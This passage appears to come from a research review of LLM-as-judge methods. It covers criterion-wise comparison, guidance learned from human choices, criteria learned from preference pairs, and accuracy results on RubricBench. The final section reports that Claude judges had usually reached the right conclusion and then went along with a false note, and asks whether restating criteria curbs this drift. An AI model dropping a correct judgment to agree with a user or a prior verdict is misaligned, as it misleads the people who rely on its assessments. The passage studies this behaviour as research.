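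Scoring responses separately can hide important differences between them. Two web pages that both meet the criterion "has a clear layout" get the same mark, even when one is plainly better. *CriterAlign* instead compares the responses directly on the criterion, and the table shows what each further step adds.

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 60.4% |
| Score each response separately on generated criteria | 55.0% |
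| Compare the two responses on each criterion | 61.8% |
| Also split criteria that end in a tie into finer ones | 62.2% |
| Also add general guidance drawn from human choices | 63.6% |
| Also discard comparisons that change with the order of the responses | 64.6% |
| Also add guidance for the particular type of task | 66.3% |

To produce the guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the judge's verdicts and explanations alongside the human choices on a separate fifth of the data. It summarised what people repeatedly cared about and what the judge had missed or overrated. The judge then received this summary when generating the criteria, comparing the responses on them and choosing a winner.

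Most of the gain comes from this guidance. When judges gave a single overall verdict without a list of criteria, adding the guidance raised accuracy from 60.4% to 64.4%. With the criteria but no guidance, accuracy was only 62.2%. This fits the finding in JudgeProfile that judges often recognise the relevant qualities but give them the wrong weight.

The guidance doesn't have to come from a stronger model. Gemma-4-31B improved from 57.7% to 64.5% with guidance it wrote itself, and to 63.7% with guidance from Claude. A model can apparently describe what its judgments have been missing when shown which responses people chose.

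### Learning criteria from choices

Sun and colleagues argue that a model asked to write a rubric describes good responses in general, with criteria that most competent answers meet, such as clarity. Human rubrics contain more of the specific points on which two similar answers differ.

Their method shows a model a request with a preferred and a rejected response, and asks which criterion separates the two. Doing this over many pairs yields a shared bank of criteria. The method then learns a general weight *w*ᵢ for each criterion and a relevance *α*ᵢ(*x*) that depends on the request *x*. Response A wins if

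*F* = Σ *α*ᵢ(*x*) *w*ᵢ *z*ᵢ

is positive. Here *z*ᵢ is +1 if only A passes criterion *i*, −1 if only B passes and 0 if they are level, with another 0.25 added or subtracted according to which response the judge considers better on it.

Suppose the bank in the savings example contains "asks for missing information", with a relevance of 0.5 and a weight of 2, and "gives a numerical answer", with a relevance of 0.3 and a weight of 1 (all invented). Response A does better on the first and B on the second, so *F* = 0.5 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 1 × 1.25 = 0.875, and A wins. *F* is much like the weighted lead in Pan and colleagues' rule, except that its weights come from human choices.

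After each round of learning, the method finds the pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right. For each pair, a model writes a plausible new response that is slightly worse than the preferred one, and the method looks for criteria that distinguish the two. It also removes criteria that are redundant or rarely useful. After three rounds, the judge applies the six most relevant criteria to each new request.

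The table compares the results on RubricBench, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge throughout.

| Source of criteria | All pairs | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| Judge's own rubric | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Learned from human choices | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| Human rubric | 83.1% | 92.5% |

The learned criteria almost match the human ones overall, without anyone writing a rubric, but they are almost 9 points behind on safety. Human choices alone don't guarantee this result, since a conventional reward model, which learns to score preferred responses higher without stating any criteria, reached only 61.0%.

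The near tie doesn't show that the learned criteria are as good as the human ones, because the learned weights may make up for weaker criteria. The training pairs also came from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets used to build RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared 13 consecutive words with the tests. This guards against memorised text, but some test pairs may still reflect the same annotators' standards as the training pairs. An application where experts and ordinary users disagree, such as crisis support, would be a harder test.

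### Earlier verdicts and pushback

No study appears to have directly tested whether restating the criterion makes a model less likely to drift towards an earlier verdict or yield to a user. The closest evidence comes from Kapetanovic and colleagues, who instructed models to analyse each criterion before scoring. This did not reliably reduce the effect of a prior score.

Reminding a judge of the criterion may do little, because the Claude judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment had usually stated the right conclusion before they went along with a false note. Repeating the criterion would have told them nothing new. A reminder seems more likely to help when an objection distracts from the criterion, such as when a user praises the style of a reply that omits a crisis line.
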